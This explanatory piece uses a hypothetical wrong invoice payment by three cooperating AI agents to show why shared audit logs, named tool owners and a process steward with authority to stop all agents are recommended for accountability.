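Suppose the pump maker pays €8,400 on a €4,800 invoice. The retrieval agent read the invoice, the planning agent scheduled the payment and the execution agent sent it. If the retrieval agent logged only that it opened the invoice, and the planning agent logged only a payment date, nobody can tell which agent introduced the wrong amount. Each agent's owner can claim that the agent worked correctly with the information it received.

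The agencies warn that agents can act differently even when the prompts look identical, so a correct rerun wouldn't prove that the first run was correct. Investigators need the messages that the agents actually exchanged, which is why the agencies recommend a single audit log for all interactions between agents. The agencies also want company policies to define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

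COSO recommends a named owner for each AI tool, with the authority to change it and responsibility for its results. In this example, the three agents involved in the wrong payment would still have three different owners. COSO also recommends a process steward for work that AI agents coordinate. For the pump maker, this could be the head of accounts payable, who would answer for the whole payment whichever agent made the mistake. That person would need the authority to stop all three agents, including any that belong to another department.
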